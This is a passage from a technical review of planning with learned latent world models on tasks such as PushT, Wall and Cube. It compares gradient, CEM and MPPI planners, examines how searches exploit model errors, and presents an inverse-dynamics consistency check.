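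The results for CEM also suggest that the training data matters. Online training raised the success rate of single CEM plans from 78% to 90% on PushT and from 32% to 54% on Wall. CEM doesn't use derivatives, so better gradients cannot explain these gains. On Wall, the simulator may have supplied correct positions to a model that had learned from faulty labels. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a model with those labels corrected, CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82%, while the same fine-tuning on the original labels barely helped. But online training lowered the success rate of single CEM plans on PointMaze from 90% to 62%.

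Comparing adversarial training with online training doesn't isolate the effect of coverage either. Adversarial training used all of the roughly 20,000 recorded trajectories for PushT and all 2,000 for PointMaze, while online training collected only 6,000 and 500 new ones. More importantly, adversarial training also shows the model new inputs. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in December that both methods "expand the region of familiar latent states". Adversarial training could therefore succeed because of broader coverage around each recorded example, smoother predictions, or both. Training with random changes of the same size would help separate these effects.

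The direct evidence for a smoother landscape is a plot of the predicted cost for one PushT problem. It covers a two-dimensional slice through the space of plans, centred on the recorded actions, with one axis pointing towards the original model's plan and the other towards the retrained model's. After adversarial training, the surface is smoother and the basin around the minimum is wider, but one slice can't show how typical this is. Agrawal and colleagues measured the model-simulator gap on a different task, PointMaze, so they don't show that smoothing the landscape closes the gap.

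A smoother landscape should mainly prevent failed searches. Another of their experiments suggests that failed searches were common on PushT. They trained a network to propose starting actions and used these instead of random ones. With the original world model and replanning, this raised success on PushT from 76% to 84%, half the gain from adversarial training. But it lowered success from 68% to 54% on PointMaze and from 80% to 32% on Wall.

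In these experiments, adding a few thousand of the planner's own plans was not enough to fix gradient planning on PushT and Wall. The results don't rule out missing coverage as a cause, and it probably was one on PointMaze. On the evidence so far, adversarial training is the better method for gradient planning, but we don't yet know why it works.

### Whether the old target dulls the model

Adversarial training changes an action and keeps the old outcome as the target. If the change is large, the model learns to underestimate how much actions affect the outcome.

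Suppose an action a moves an object by 0.5a, and the recorded actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the actions and keeps the old targets, the best linear model predicts a movement of about 0.48a. With a noise standard deviation of 1, it predicts 0.25a. The planner would then choose actions twice as large as needed, as it did with the faulty Wall model.

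Worst-case changes behave differently. In this example, solving the min-max problem exactly leaves the response at 0.5a while ε is below about 0.8. Above that, the response falls quickly, to 0.25a at ε = 1 and to zero at about ε = 1.25. The single-step attack lies between the two cases because its random start partly determines the direction of the change.

For the main results, Agrawal and colleagues list action radii of 0.02 on PushT and 0.08 on PointMaze and Wall. If the actions are scaled to a standard deviation near 1, these radii would weaken the response by less than 1%.

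They also varied the action and image-feature radii separately on Wall, from zero to one standard deviation of a training batch. Changing the action radius made no consistent difference, even at a full standard deviation. Large changes to the features did considerable harm, probably because they turn one state's features into another's and give the model contradictory targets.

This is some evidence against dulling, but Wall with replanning is an easy test. An agent that moves too far can correct itself in the next round, and the original Wall model already underestimated the effect of actions by half. Single plans on PushT would be a stricter test, because a push that is too strong can turn the block the wrong way.

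The grid of radii in the same ablation includes a setting where both the action and feature radii are zero, which is extra training with no attack. Agrawal and colleagues report no consistent difference for action radii from zero to one and feature radii from zero to 0.5. If this holds when both are zero, extra training alone could explain the gain on Wall. It is less likely to explain the gains on the other tasks, where adversarial training helped single gradient plans much more than online training did.

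### When the distance to the goal misleads

Both retraining methods keep the encoder fixed, so they don't change what the distance between the predicted features and the goal's features measures. That distance can be a poor measure of success even when every prediction is correct. If it hardly depends on the angle of a block, for example, a plan can end close to the goal in feature space with the block turned the wrong way. The plan then fails even though the predicted and true costs are both low and the model-simulator gap is zero, so better predictions would not help.

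Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* how this can happen even when the features contain the block's pose. (JEPA models predict features instead of images.) They prove that a feature's expected share of the squared distance between two states is proportional to its variance. Suppose 99 features are irrelevant to the task and each have variance 1, while one feature holds the object's position, scaled down to a variance of 0.01. A decoder can recover the position exactly by multiplying that feature by ten, but the feature makes up only 0.01% of the expected squared distance.

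One test compared the distance between two images, measured in each model's features, with the distance between their true states. On PushT, the rank correlation was 0.70 for DINO-WM's features and only 0.13 for LeWM's, although simple decoders could recover most of the state from both. On the Cube task, the correlations were 0.46 for DINO-WM and 0.00 for LeWM.

Their method, SCALE, adds a term to LeWM's training that rewards correlation between the two kinds of distance. It needs the true states during training but not during planning. Across five tasks, it raised the success rate, averaged over several search budgets, by 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points with CEM and by 2.5 to 10.2 points with iCEM, Pinneri and colleagues' version of CEM.

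As a control, Hu and colleagues trained LeWM to make the state easy to decode without changing the distances. SCALE did better than this control on four of the five tasks, which supports their account. On PushT, however, the control did slightly better than SCALE with iCEM (69.1% against 68.3%). The original LeWM also beat DINO-WM there (63.9% against 51.7%), despite its much lower correlation. So distances that match the true state help, but they don't determine which model plans best.

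Hu and colleagues also bound how much worse the selected plan can be than the best of M candidates. The bound has one term for misaligned distances and one for prediction errors, so perfect predictions remove only the second. The bound is very loose. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the first term alone allows a gap of about 11 standard deviations of the candidates' squared distances to the goal.

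*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a LeWM model in a two-room environment reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Among three versions of the model, the most accurate one-step predictor planned best at short range, but the least accurate planned best at long range. The paper attributes the failures to the planning objective and argues that the model already contained what was needed. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) similarly argues that accurate predictions and varied features don't guarantee an objective that is easy to optimize.

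### Training the encoder for planning

Wang and colleagues provide the main evidence on latent geometry for gradient planners. Their results also help separate the effect of straighter paths from that of training part of the encoder. They added a small trainable projector network on top of DINOv2, which reduced each image patch from 384 numbers to 8. The table shows the success rate of single gradient plans, in percent.

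| Features | Wall | PointMaze, U-shaped | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 56.0 |
| With projector | 80.0 | 44.0 | 70.0 |
| With projector and straightening | 90.7 | 94.0 | 77.3 |

On Wall and PushT, most of the improvement came before Wang and colleagues added the straightening penalty. They explain that training features to be predictable already straightens the features' paths somewhat. The smaller state may also help, since training leaves far fewer of its directions uncontrolled. In the U-shaped maze, the penalty itself produced most of the improvement.

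Better geometry does not remove prediction errors. With PushT goals 50 steps away, single plans succeeded only 3.3% of the time with frozen features and 13.3% with the projector and straightening. In one failed example, the predicted rollout drifted from what happened.

Making the features smoother can also discard information, which is the subject of *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An encoder trained together with its predictor can make prediction trivial by giving every image the same features. Stop-gradient, a common defence, holds the target features fixed during each update. Ren and colleagues instead let the target features change and require a minimum variation along random directions. The encoder then learns to shrink whatever the predictor can't predict, which removes noise and makes the paths smoother.

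Smoothness was measured by dividing the length of a path through feature space by its length after averaging neighbouring points. Across two mazes and Reacher, the three methods with the most jagged paths also planned worst. The match between long-range distances in feature space and distances in the maze predicted success less well. This is consistent with a planner that replans every few steps and so depends mostly on nearby distances.

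The smoother features have a drawback when the agent has to move an object. A block in PushT stays still until the pusher touches it, so the agent's actions explain little of its motion, and the encoder can drop the block in favour of more predictable features. A linear decoder recovered the block's pose from the smoother features less accurately than guessing the average would. CEM still solved 75% of PushT problems with these features, compared with 44% for stop-gradient, so the planner must have used some information that the linear decoder missed.

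Ren and colleagues reduced the loss by making some features change slowly and by having the predictor copy the current state and add only the expected change. With both additions, success rose to 87.3% on PushT and from 76.9% to 89.1% on Cube. Adding the straightening penalty to stop-gradient gave 62.1% on PushT and 85.4% on Cube. All these results, like those of Hu and colleagues, use CEM with replanning. They therefore show that the encoder strongly affects planning, but not whether the encoder reduces the number of adversarial plans that gradient descent finds.

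## Whether CEM and MPPI also produce adversarial plans

An agent that replans can recover from an adversarial plan, so its success rate doesn't measure how often a single search ends in one. Tian and colleagues therefore studied single searches by CEM and MPPI on three released world models. Both planners sometimes replaced a plan that worked with one that worked only in the model. Depending on the task, this happened in anywhere from almost none to most of the problems where they had found a working plan.

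### Carrying out the plan after every iteration

The test has four steps:

1. Run one search with the planner's usual budget, and save its plan after every iteration.
2. Carry out each saved plan in the simulator, always from the same start state.
3. Count the problems that at least one of these plans solves.
4. Of those, count the problems that the final plan fails. Their share is the adversarial rate.

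Tian and colleagues ran CEM with DINO-WM on 148 problems in the Wall environment and executed the mean action sequence of CEM's distribution after each iteration. The success rate peaked at 56% at iteration 11 and fell to 39% by iteration 30, where the search normally ends. When they extended the search to iteration 60, it fell further, to 28%.

The median predicted cost fell throughout the 30 iterations, but the median true cost rose after iteration 11. Both costs use the same distance between features, so the growing gap came from wrong predictions rather than a misleading distance to the goal.

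CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the two, the failing final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one. Increasing the candidates per iteration from 300 to 900 didn't help much. With 900, CEM solved 45% of the Wall problems, and its success rate on Cube fell from 64% to 59%.

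The adversarial rate can overstate the harm done by a long search. If each of the 30 plans for a problem had an independent 50% chance of success, nearly every problem would be solved at some iteration and the final plan would fail on about half of them, even though the search never got worse. Something like this probably happened on Cube. The final plan failed on 25 of the 152 problems that CEM had solved at some point, but it solved only about nine fewer problems than the plan from the best iteration. On Wall, the final plan solved about 25 fewer problems than the plan from iteration 11, so the decline there is real.

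### Rates across models, tasks and planners

Tian and colleagues applied the test to thirteen combinations. JEPA-WM is the world model Terver and colleagues released with their comparison of planners. In TwoRoom, as in Wall, an agent must pass through a door into another room. Each entry in the table gives the adversarial rate and, in brackets, how many of the problems that were solved at some iteration ended with a final plan that failed. A dash marks an untested combination.

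| Task and world model | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher, LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube, LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT, LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
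| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. Tian and colleagues treat these as two groups, and they found the same division for ten of the combinations on a separate set of problems. The boundary is still not very sharp, because the difference between losing 15 problems out of 104 (14%) and 15 out of 178 (8%) could easily be due to chance.

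MPPI had a higher rate than CEM on Wall with both models, and about the same rate on Cube and TwoRoom. This fits the earlier argument that MPPI gives most of the weight to a few samples with very low predicted cost. But Tian and colleagues had to adapt MPPI themselves for DINO-WM and LeWM, so its settings may suit those models less well than CEM's do.

### How errors take over the ranking

To see why later iterations did worse on Wall, Tian and colleagues executed 50 of CEM's candidate action sequences from a given iteration. At iteration 10, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so more than half of the predicted advantage of one candidate over another was model error.

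This is what we would expect from the optimizer's curse. If the true costs c of the candidates and the model's errors e are independent, the share of a predicted difference that is real is

Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance over the candidates. A share of 85% means that the errors have about 0.18 times the variance of the true costs, and a share of 44% means about 1.3 times. The errors don't have to grow for this to happen. As CEM narrows its distribution, the candidates become more alike, and the differences between their true costs can shrink faster than the differences between their errors. On Wall the independence assumption is doubtful, though, because the error grew with the size of the actions.

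### The mislabelled positions in Wall

The Wall model takes both the image and the agent's position as input, and it learned from the faulty position labels mentioned earlier. In the released recordings, an action of size 1 moves the agent two units in the images but only one unit in the stored positions, and the model learned both rates.

If the goal is 20 units away, the actions should add up to 10, but the predicted position reaches the goal only when they add up to 20. An agent that carries out the larger plan travels 40 units unless a wall stops it. The error may also explain why success peaked early. If CEM's average actions start small and grow during the search, they can pass through the right size before settling on one that is too large.

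Tian and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning the model on corrected positions.

| Wall model | Success of CEM's final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 39% | 52% |
| Positions corrected with the simulator | 82% | 5% |
| Positions read from the images | 85% | 3% |

On 50 problems, the same fine-tuning with the original labels gave only 42% success, compared with 84% with corrected ones.

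This weakens the case that sampling planners are generally prone to adversarial plans. Four of the seven high rates come from Wall, and Terver and colleagues trained JEPA-WM on the same Wall recordings. If correcting the labels helped JEPA-WM as much as it helped DINO-WM, only Reacher and the two Cube combinations would still have high rates. The label error can't explain those three, which come from a different model trained on different data.

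Wall is still a fair test of the planners, because learned models often contain systematic errors that a validation loss doesn't detect. CEM and MPPI both exploited this one. A lower validation loss also doesn't guarantee fewer adversarial plans. In the released TwoRoom model, the stored averages that the network uses to normalise its internal signals were inaccurate. Recomputing them cut the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

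### Recognising and preventing the failing plans

An agent could discard adversarial plans if it could recognise them before acting, but the earlier results from Tian and colleagues showed that novelty scores barely separate failing plans from working ones. The table compares those scores with the others they tried. Each number is the chance that a failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a working one, so 50% is equivalent to random guessing.

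| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 47% | 46% |
| Best other novelty score | 56% | 63% |
| Largest action in the plan | 61% | 50% |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 63% | 56% |

The predicted cost can't identify adversarial plans here because CEM has already made it low for every late plan. Novelty scores also fail, because a low predicted cost means that the predicted final state resembles the goal image, which is ordinary. On Cube, the predicted final states of 95% of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as a real image would be.

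The actions are slightly more informative on Wall, where many failing plans use actions that are too large. But clipping actions to the training range prevented only some of the failures there, raising success from 39% to 52%. On Cube, where only 3% of planned actions were outside the range before clipping, it did not lower the adversarial rate, and success fell from 64% to 61%.

The TwoRoom results show that the adversarial rate alone can be a misleading measure of a planner. Clipping cut the rate from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%. The clipped planner rarely lost a solution it had found, but it found one for only about 141 of the 200 problems, compared with 165 without clipping.

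### How much replanning hides

On Wall, CEM solved 88% of the problems with replanning and 39% without it. Part of this difference comes from the length of the search, because the released replanning protocol also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans start to get worse. The first plan from these shorter searches solved 54% of the problems, so the shorter search accounts for about 15 percentage points of the difference and the second plan for the other 34.

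The benefit was smaller with LeWM, whose protocol also allows two plans. Success rose from 64% to 70% on Cube and from 77% to 85% on TwoRoom. If the model mispredicts a whole class of actions, the second search can run into the same error as the first.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* counts the failures left after each round of planning, using DINO-WM and DDP-WM, a related model with a different predictor. On Wall and PointMaze together, the released CEM planner failed in 179 of 600 episodes after the first round and 33 after the third. On PushT with DDP-WM, two more rounds reduced the failures only from 23 to 19 of 150 episodes. An agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze can usually go back, but a bad push may leave the block somewhere harder to correct. These counts include all kinds of failure, so they show how many first-round failures replanning can hide but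 not how many of the first plans were adversarial.

### Failures with other causes

CEM can also fail when there are no model errors to exploit. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator on 16 Metaworld tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and replanned after every step. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% when it was 20 steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps.

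Alrasheed and colleagues blame the way the planner scores its plans. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp an object, and a planner that scores only the next five steps counts the greater distance but not the later benefit. Planning 30 steps ahead raised the learned model's success with replanning from 30% to 52%, but took six times as much computation. Failures of this kind can't raise the adversarial rate much, because the test counts only problems that a plan of the same length had already solved.

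A planner may also miss a plan with a low predicted cost. *Search or Scoring?* checks for this by computing the predicted cost of a solution known to work. If that cost is lower than the cost of every recorded candidate, the search failed, since CEM would have chosen the solution had it tried it. Otherwise, CEM had a candidate whose predicted cost was no higher than the known solution's, and the paper calls this a scoring failure.

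On PushT, 29 of CEM's 34 failures with DINO-WM were search failures, as were 23 of its 28 failures with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld with DINO-WM, all 67 of CEM's failures were scoring failures. The known solutions there had a true cost of zero but an average predicted cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for CEM's choices. The cost ranked a success ahead of a failure 94% of the time when computed from the simulator's images, but only 54% of the time when computed from the model's predictions.

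The paper then made the PushT models worse by storing the predictor's numbers with fewer bits, keeping the tasks and planner the same. With DINO-WM, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. JEPA-WM had no scoring failures at 6 bits but also reached 100% at 3 bits. This is good evidence that model quality determines whether CEM's failures come from exploited errors or missed plans.

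On Wall, *Search or Scoring?* classifies 19 of 25 failures as search failures. This does not necessarily contradict Tian and colleagues, because one failure can count in both tests. CEM may give up a working plan for a failing one with a lower predicted cost, and never try a third plan whose predicted cost is lower still. The known solution on Wall was a scripted path through the door, and CEM often stayed on the starting side.

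*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* also found that better sampling can prevent many failures without changing the model. The released CEM planner draws the five actions in each block independently, so they partly cancel out. On Wall with replanning, drawing one action and holding it for the whole block reduced DINO-WM's failures from 13 to 2 out of 150. Over nine combinations of model and task, failures fell from 135 to 61 out of 1,188, so at least 55% of them were avoidable with the same models. The paper counts both missed plans and exploited errors as search error, so we can't tell from that figure how many of the avoided failures were adversarial.

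### Averaged plans and single samples

The same paper gives some evidence that returning an average protects CEM. It compared CEM, which returns the mean of its elites, with the Nevergrad planner, which returns the single sample with the lowest predicted cost. Both planned with JEPA-WM on 24 PushT problems and held each sampled action for a whole block.

| Planner | Problems solved | Median predicted cost | Median true cost | Movements outside the training range |
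|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| Nevergrad | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

The predicted cost of CEM's plans was nearly right, while the actual cost of Nevergrad's plans was four times the predicted cost. An average of several plans tends to be less extreme than any one of them, which would keep it closer to the training data. However, the two planners also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Tian and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they changed only which plan MPPI returned. On Wall with JEPA-WM, the mean plan solved 60% of the problems and a sampled plan solved 56%.

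Averaging also failed to protect CEM in a hierarchical planner. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added an upper level to LeWM that plans with macro-actions, which are learned codes that each represent a longer stretch of movement. CEM chooses a sequence of macro-actions, and the first state the upper model predicts becomes a subgoal for the ordinary LeWM planner.

They compared the predictions with recorded PushT trajectories. The upper model's prediction missed the recorded final state by a squared error of 0.216 when it was given the recorded macro-actions, and by 0.011 when it was given the ones CEM chose. CEM's plan therefore scored about 20 times better than the movements that had actually led there. Its intermediate state was further from the recorded one, with an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 for the recorded macro-actions. A good plan could take a different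 route, so this alone doesn't prove that the subgoals were bad. But with goals 50 steps away, the lower planner succeeded 73% of the time with subgoals from recordings and 39% of the time with subgoals from CEM.

Caselli and colleagues then restricted CEM to small changes around macro-actions from the training data. The success rate rose from 39% to 49% for goals 50 steps away, and from 15% to 33% for goals 75 steps away. CEM also did better in the Half-cheetah experiments when it was kept near the training data.

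### CEM's reputation for robustness

Agrawal and colleagues wrote that CEM "appears more robust to model error" than gradient descent because its average model-simulator gap stayed near zero across 50 PointMaze trajectories. Tian and colleagues tested the same combination of model, task and planner and found no adversarial plans among the 50 problems that CEM solved. They checked each problem separately, which also addresses the concern that an average near zero could hide individual failures. With only 50 problems, the true rate of adversarial plans could still be as high as about 6%.

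The two studies' results therefore agree on PointMaze, but it would be a mistake to extend them to other tasks. On Wall, predicted and true costs fell together for the first 11 iterations, so CEM would have looked robust there too if the search had stopped by then. CEM's robustness depends on how accurate the model is on the plans CEM reaches and on how long the search continues.

Tian and colleagues did not test gradient planners, so their results don't show whether CEM and MPPI produce fewer adversarial plans than gradient descent. Liu and colleagues made the closest measurement for a gradient planner, on AntMaze, where the true error stopped falling after the first ten updates but did not clearly rise. We can't compare this with CEM's decline on Wall, because the task and model were different and Liu and colleagues measured distance to a subgoal instead of success. A fair comparison would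 run both kinds of planner on the same model and problems, and execute their plans after every iteration.

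## Checking a plan against the model's own prediction

As the novelty scores showed, it is hard to tell from a plan's predicted states alone whether the plan will fail. A planner can also check those states against the actions that are supposed to produce them. It infers actions from the predicted states and penalizes plans in which these differ from the planned actions.

This requires an inverse-dynamics model q, which predicts the action from two successive states:

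âₜ = q(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Poke by Poking*, trained a model of this kind on more than 100,000 pokes a robot made at objects on a table. The robot then used the model to choose pokes that would move an object to a target position. They noted that such models are hard to train because several actions can lead from one state to the same next state.

### ACID

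In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) use the inverse model to penalize plans. They point out that the usual cost depends only on the last predicted state, so a plan can score well even if no real action could produce the transitions leading to it. At every step, their planner infers an action from consecutive predicted states and adds the difference between the inferred and planned actions to the cost. A weight that adapts to the scale of the cost keeps the two terms in balance.

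The penalty was tested with four world models on six tasks, which included moving rigid and deformable objects, controlling jointed bodies and navigating from images. It consistently improved planning, and planners that used it needed much less computation to match the accuracy of planners without it.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies a similar test to robot models that generate the actions and the predicted future together. It scores each candidate by how well its actions match the motion that an inverse model infers from the predicted future.

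ACID's inverse model predicts an action in a single step, and Tian and colleagues point out that this prediction is the average of all the actions that fit the two states. That works well if only one action fits, but DINO-WM and LeWM predict one state for every block of five actions, and many blocks fit the same two states.

### Five actions between two states

Suppose an agent moves along a line, and each action is the distance it moves. The blocks (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) both move it by 1, so they connect the same two states. If the training data favours no particular order, the best guess for each action is 0.2 in both cases. Suppose also that a third block, (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), moves the agent by 2, but the world model predicts a movement of 1.

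| Block | Real movement | Predicted movement | Squared error, separate actions | Squared error, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

Comparing the actions one by one penalizes the correctly predicted second block more than the mispredicted third one, while comparing only the sums penalizes just the third.

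Tian and colleagues show that the error over separate actions always splits into two parts. For a block a of five actions and an inferred block â,

‖â − a‖² = (1/5)‖Σâ − Σa‖² + ‖â′ − a′‖²

where Σ adds up the actions in a block and the prime means that the block's average has been subtracted from each action. If the two states determine only the sum, the second part penalizes good plans for differences that no network could infer. Tian and colleagues therefore keep only the first part and call the result the round-trip check.

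On TwoRoom, one network was trained to infer the sum of five actions and another to infer each action separately. On held-out data, the first had an R² of 0.96 and the second had −0.04, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Using a network with more than twenty times as many parameters and three times as much training raised the R² for the separate actions by at most 0.02.

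Inverse models also get worse when the two states are further apart. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) reports an R² of −4.55 on Cube and −16.8 on PushT when the states are ten steps apart. The paper uses the inferred actions only as a rough starting plan for CEM.

### The penalty

For the round-trip check, q is a small network that outputs the sum of a block. Tian and colleagues train it on consecutive encoded frames from the world model's own training data, which takes 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube. The world model doesn't change. If bₜ is the sum of the planned actions in block t and H is the number of blocks, the residual of a plan is

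r = (1/H) Σₜ ‖q(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − bₜ‖²

where the states come from the rollout. The planner then minimises

C + λr, with λ = β × sd(C)/sd(r)

Here sd is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current iteration. ACID uses the same normalization. If the predicted costs have a standard deviation of 2 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1, then β = 1 gives λ = 20, so a change of one standard deviation in either has the same effect on the ranking. Tian and colleagues choose β from four values between 0.25 and 2, using about 50 separate problems per task.

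Suppose the model wrongly gives an adversarial plan a lower predicted cost than a genuine one. The penalty reverses this ranking when

λ (r_adv − r_gen) > C_gen − C_adv

For example, suppose the genuine plan has a predicted cost of 0.5 and a residual of 0.04, while the adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a residual of 0.10. The planner prefers the genuine plan if λ is above 0.4/0.06, or about 6.7. If the two residuals are equal, no weight is large enough, and if the adversarial plan has the smaller residual, the penalty increases its advantage. The check therefore depends on the empirical fact that adversarial plans usually have larger residuals than genuine plans.

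### Results with CEM and MPPI

The table gives the success rate of single plans without replanning, in percent, next to the adversarial rate of the planner alone.

| Task, world model and planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM, MPPI | 68 | 24 | 55 |
| Wall, DINO-WM, CEM | 52 | 39 | 76 |
| Reacher, LeWM, CEM | 47 | 37 | 41 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM, MPPI | 32 | 56 | 94 |
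| Cube, LeWM, MPPI | 17 | 62 | 72 |
| Cube, LeWM, CEM | 16 | 64 | 79 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM, CEM | 14 | 71 | 75 |
| PushT, LeWM, CEM | 8 | 82 | 81 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM, CEM | 7 | 77 | 81 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM, MPPI | 7 | 86 | 80 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM, CEM | 6 | 67 | 52 |
| PushT, DINO-WM, CEM | 0 | 92 | 88 |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM, CEM | 0 | 100 | 92 |

All seven planners with an adversarial rate above 10% improved, and chance would not easily explain the improvement in five of them. On Wall with DINO-WM, CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. CEM's success rate came close to the 82% that Tian and colleagues reached by fine-tuning the world model on corrected position labels, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

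The check also made the ranking of candidates more reliable. At iteration 20 on Wall, 80% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs, compared with 44% for CEM alone.

MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM gained the most from the check, and with it beat CEM on the same problems. This is possibly because MPPI gives most of the weight to a few samples with very low costs, so penalizing the worst of those samples changes its plan a lot.

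Replanning makes the check less useful on Wall, where the agent can usually recover from a bad first plan. The check raised success there from 54% to 66% after one plan, but only from 88% to 89% after two. On Cube, the check raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

Comparing separate actions, as ACID does, also raised the success rate of single CEM plans, to 64% on Wall and 71% on Cube. But with replanning, it lowered success on Wall from 88% to 76%. Tian and colleagues used their own small network for this comparison, with ACID's published weights of 0.5 for DINO-WM and 0.07 for LeWM, so they did not test ACID exactly as Seo and colleagues built it. They had also tuned the weight of their own penalty for each task, but their penalty on sums of actions still did better on all three tasks when both penalties had the same weight.

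### Early stopping, longer searches and ensembles

CEM's plans on Wall get worse after iteration 11, but stopping the search early gives much worse results than running all 30 iterations with the check. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point on separate problems and got 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube.

A larger search budget doesn't replace the check either. Each entry below gives CEM's success rate alone and then with the check, in percent.

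| Candidates × iterations | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 (released) | 39, 76 | 64, 79 | 77, 81 |
| 900 × 30 | 45, 78 | 59, 78 | 76, 85 |
| 300 × 60 | 28, 65 | 64, 82 | 75, 80 |

On Wall, success fell from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 iterations, even with the check. The longer search apparently found plans that score too well under the world model and that the inverse model doesn't penalize. We would expect this from any learned penalty because of the optimizer's curse. On Cube and TwoRoom, the longer search made little difference.

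Penalizing disagreement among five predictors raised success on Wall to 61%, which is also lower than the success rate with the check. The 15-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Tian and colleagues retrained four of the predictors and used the same normalization for both penalties. Disagreement can reveal only errors that differ between the predictors. If all five learned from the same faulty position labels, they would largely share the most important error in this task.

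The check also takes much less compute than an ensemble. Its network has at most 4.3% as many parameters as the world model's predictor, and the check added 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

### Where the check lowers success

Five of the six planners with a low adversarial rate did worse with the check. The largest drop was on PushT with JEPA-WM, from 67% to 52%, or about ten of 67 problems. On PointMaze, CEM solved all 50 problems without the check and 92% with it. Most of these drops are small enough that they could be due to chance. But when nearly all of a planner's final plans are genuine, the penalty has little to correct, and errors in the inverse model can only push the search away from good plans.

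Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and using the check only where it is high. Across 14 settings, the rank correlation between the adversarial rate and the gain from the check was 0.85. Measuring the adversarial rate requires executing many plans from the same start state, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical on a real robot.

Reacher is the main exception to the correlation. It had an adversarial rate of 47%, but the check raised success by only four points. Its actions are torques on an arm's joints, and their effects don't simply add up over a block.

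When actions are forces, an inverse model given only the positions before and after a block of actions can't recover the sum of those actions. Suppose a ball starts at rest, and each step adds the action to its velocity and then the velocity to its position. The block (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) moves the ball by 5, because it rolls at speed 1 for five steps. The block (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) also moves it by 5, all in the last step, but its actions sum to 5 instead of 1.

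### Plans that pass the check and still fail

A zero residual means the inverse model agrees with the world model, but both can be wrong. In the earlier motor example, the recorded actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and s′ = 0.9s + 0.5a describes all the recordings exactly. An inverse model can fit them equally well with a = (s′ − 0.9s)/0.5. If it follows the same formula outside the recorded range, it recovers a planned action of 0.77 exactly and the residual is zero, although the real motor delivers only 0.5.

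The denoising penalty would have pulled that action back into the range. On Cube, by contrast, the failing plans mostly use ordinary actions, so clipping didn't help, but the check did.

The check works on Wall even though the inverse model learned from the same faulty recordings as the world model, probably because only the stored positions were wrong, not the images. A plan that brings both the predicted image and the predicted position to the goal has to break the two-to-one ratio between their movements in the recordings, so the inverse model infers a sum that doesn't match the planned one. If the images had contained the same error as the positions, the two models would probably have agreed and the check would have missed it.

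An inverse model also gives an answer for pairs of states that no action connects. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), an inverse model recovered the actions between consecutive recorded states with an R² of 0.993. But when it inferred actions along a straight line through feature space from the start to the goal, the plans were poor. The check uses states from a rollout instead of a straight line, but it still tests only whether the inferred action matches the planned one, not whether the transition is possible.

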